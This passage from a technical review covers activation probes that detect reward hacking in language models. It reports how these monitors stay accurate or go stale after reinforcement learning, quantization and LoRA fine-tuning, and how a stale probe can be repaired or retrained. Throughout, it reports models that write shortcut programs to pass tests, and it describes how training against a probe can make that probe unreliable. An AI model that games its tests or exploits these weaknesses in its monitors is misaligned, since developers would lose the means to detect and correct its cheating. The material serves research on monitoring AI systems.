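A more direct approach is to run the same responses through several checkpoints. Jiang and colleagues ran 319 programs, 89 of them shortcuts, through Qwen3-8B and 71 versions of it trained with reinforcement learning. For each version, they used a J-lens to express the average difference between shortcuts and honest programs as scores over the vocabulary, then compared these scores with the original model's.

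The mean cosine similarity was 0.95 for activations averaged over the program's tokens and 0.61 at the end of the honesty question. Training seems to have changed how the models responded to the question more than how they represented the code, which would be a reason to prefer probes that read activations while the model writes the program. However, the first figure averages over hundreds of tokens and the second uses one. Averaging removes noise, so some of the gap would probably appear even if training had affected both equally.

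When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept the training texts the same in their four-way comparison, RET did about as well with activations from before GPT-OSS-20B learned to hack as with activations from afterwards.

They describe the training in between as one small update. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves each original weight matrix W in place and learns a correction to it,

W′ = W + BA,

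where B and A are long, thin matrices. Training also included a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. A larger update, or a long series of small ones, could have moved the activations further.

#### Monitoring a model while it learns

Training a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable, so developers who do this should keep checking the probe against independent labels.

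Jiang and colleagues ran such a check on a MultiMax probe that they kept fixed while using its scores to reduce the reward for shortcuts. They had GPT-5.4 label the passing solutions that Qwen3-8B wrote during training, and calculated the probe's AUROC on them. The AUROC was 0.999 in the first 20 steps, 0.94 in steps 61 to 120, 0.89 in steps 121 to 240 and 0.98 in steps 241 to 360.

The dip to 0.89 came when the model had mostly stopped cheating, which left few shortcuts to measure with. The figure of 0.94, for instance, rests on 36 shortcuts, and its 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 1.00. The scores don't decline steadily, but they are too imprecise to rule out a modest decline. In a similar run with the larger Qwen3-14B, that model's own probe scored 0.993 over 120 steps, on labelled solutions that included 174 shortcuts.

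Ustaomeroglu and Qu avoided the shortage of hacks by reusing the 553 labelled responses from their main test. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 720 steps, using RET's scores to adjust the reward, and ran those responses through the model at steps 360 and 720. RET still flagged nearly all the hacks at its original threshold. It also did better than logistic regression in the same test, both on tokens and on whole responses.

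This answers a narrower question more precisely. RET could still detect known hacks after the weights had changed, but the trained models hadn't written the responses it was tested on. If a later checkpoint developed a different kind of hack, testing on the old responses wouldn't show that RET was missing it.

### Monitors that go stale

The results after reinforcement learning are encouraging, but they come from a few models and mostly from one kind of task. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested old probes on a wider range of updates, and the results were much less encouraging. The probes were logistic regressions on activations at the last token of a user's prompt in Gemma-2-2B or Qwen2.5-7B. Each was meant to detect one of four things, such as a harmful request or personal information, but none of the four was reward hacking.

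Duan trained each probe on the original model, froze the probe and tested it on the model after each of twelve kinds of update. Some updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Others were LoRA fine-tuning on general instructions, safety or the removal of personal information. With six layers and five training samples for each probe, this gave 2,520 combinations.

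| Update | Median change in AUROC | Fell by at least 0.05 | Fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three families) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization barely harms probes, presumably because it is designed to preserve everything the model computes. Fine-tuning is not, and even small updates to the weights can harm probes. Duan's LoRA matrices had rank 16, so adapting a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix means training fewer than 1% as many parameters as the matrix contains.

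The 43.3% is less reliable than a figure from 720 independent tests would be. The 720 combinations come from only six fine-tuned models, three for each original, and results from different layers and training samples within one model are not independent. However, three separate runs of the safety fine-tuning gave similar results, so the figure is not due to a single unlucky run.

#### Which probes are fragile?

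The four probes differed a great deal. These figures cover all the updates, including quantization.

| What the probe detects | Median AUROC before | Median change | Fell by at least 0.05 | Median change in recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | −7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | −10 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | −12 points |
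| Unsafe requests among safe ones that sound similar | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | −3 points |

The probes that worked best beforehand were also the most stable, partly because AUROC changes slowly near the top of its scale. If scores are normally distributed, losing a fifth of the separation between two classes lowers an AUROC of 0.993 to 0.976, and an AUROC of 0.847 to 0.794. Only the second loss would count as a large drop in Duan's table. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that reward-hacking probes, many of which start above 0.98, will be stable.

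The measure does not account for everything. By the same conversion, the median probe for personal information lost about 30% of its separation, while the median probe for unsafe requests lost about 8%. Duan suggests that personal information is a fine detail of the text, which fine-tuning may displace more easily than a broad concept such as harm. Some of the fine-tuning also directly changed how the models handled personal information. It is hard to say which case reward hacking resembles, because a probe may respond to a fine detail, such as an always-equal object, or to the broad concept of taking a shortcut.

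The last column shows why relying on AUROC can mislead. The high-stakes probe lost only 0.014 of AUROC but 12 points of recall at a 1% false-alarm rate. Measuring recall at a fixed false-alarm rate also resets the threshold to fit the new scores, so a monitor that kept its old threshold after the update could do even worse.

In a smaller check of only 12 combinations, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 AUROC, and probes that read the prompt lost 0.030. The check matters here because a reward-hacking monitor usually reads the response.

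These results seem at odds with RET's stability. RET may be more stable because it combines evidence from many tokens, while each of Duan's probes uses only one. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting may also disturb activations less than fine-tuning on new text does. Testing a linear hacking probe on the same model after both kinds of training would help separate these explanations. The rank of the correction can't explain the difference, because RET still worked after a rank-32 update.

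#### Repairing a stale probe

When a probe goes stale, the information it detected is usually still present in the model. Duan's new probes, trained on the updated models, recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC across 42 combinations. The models still separated the same classes linearly, but in a slightly different direction, much like the rotated points in the two-dimensional example.

Duan therefore tried to realign the activations without labels, by fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones for each update and layer. Of 216 combinations, 111 needed repair, and the maps repaired all of them. The scores of the probes for personal information, which had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15, returned almost exactly to their original values. Maps fitted to mismatched prompts made the probes perform worse, so the repair depended on comparing the two models on the same text.

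A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half the lost AUROC, which is a fairly low standard. For reward hacking, the choice of texts used to fit the map may also matter. Honest programs alone would provide little information about the direction in which hacks differ from them, so a map fitted only on those programs could leave that direction uncorrected.

A developer who still has the labelled responses can avoid this problem by running them through the updated model and retraining the probe on the new activations. The labels describe the text, so they remain valid when the weights change. After any substantial fine-tuning, it is probably safer to retrain the probe this way and test it on some newly labelled responses from the updated model.
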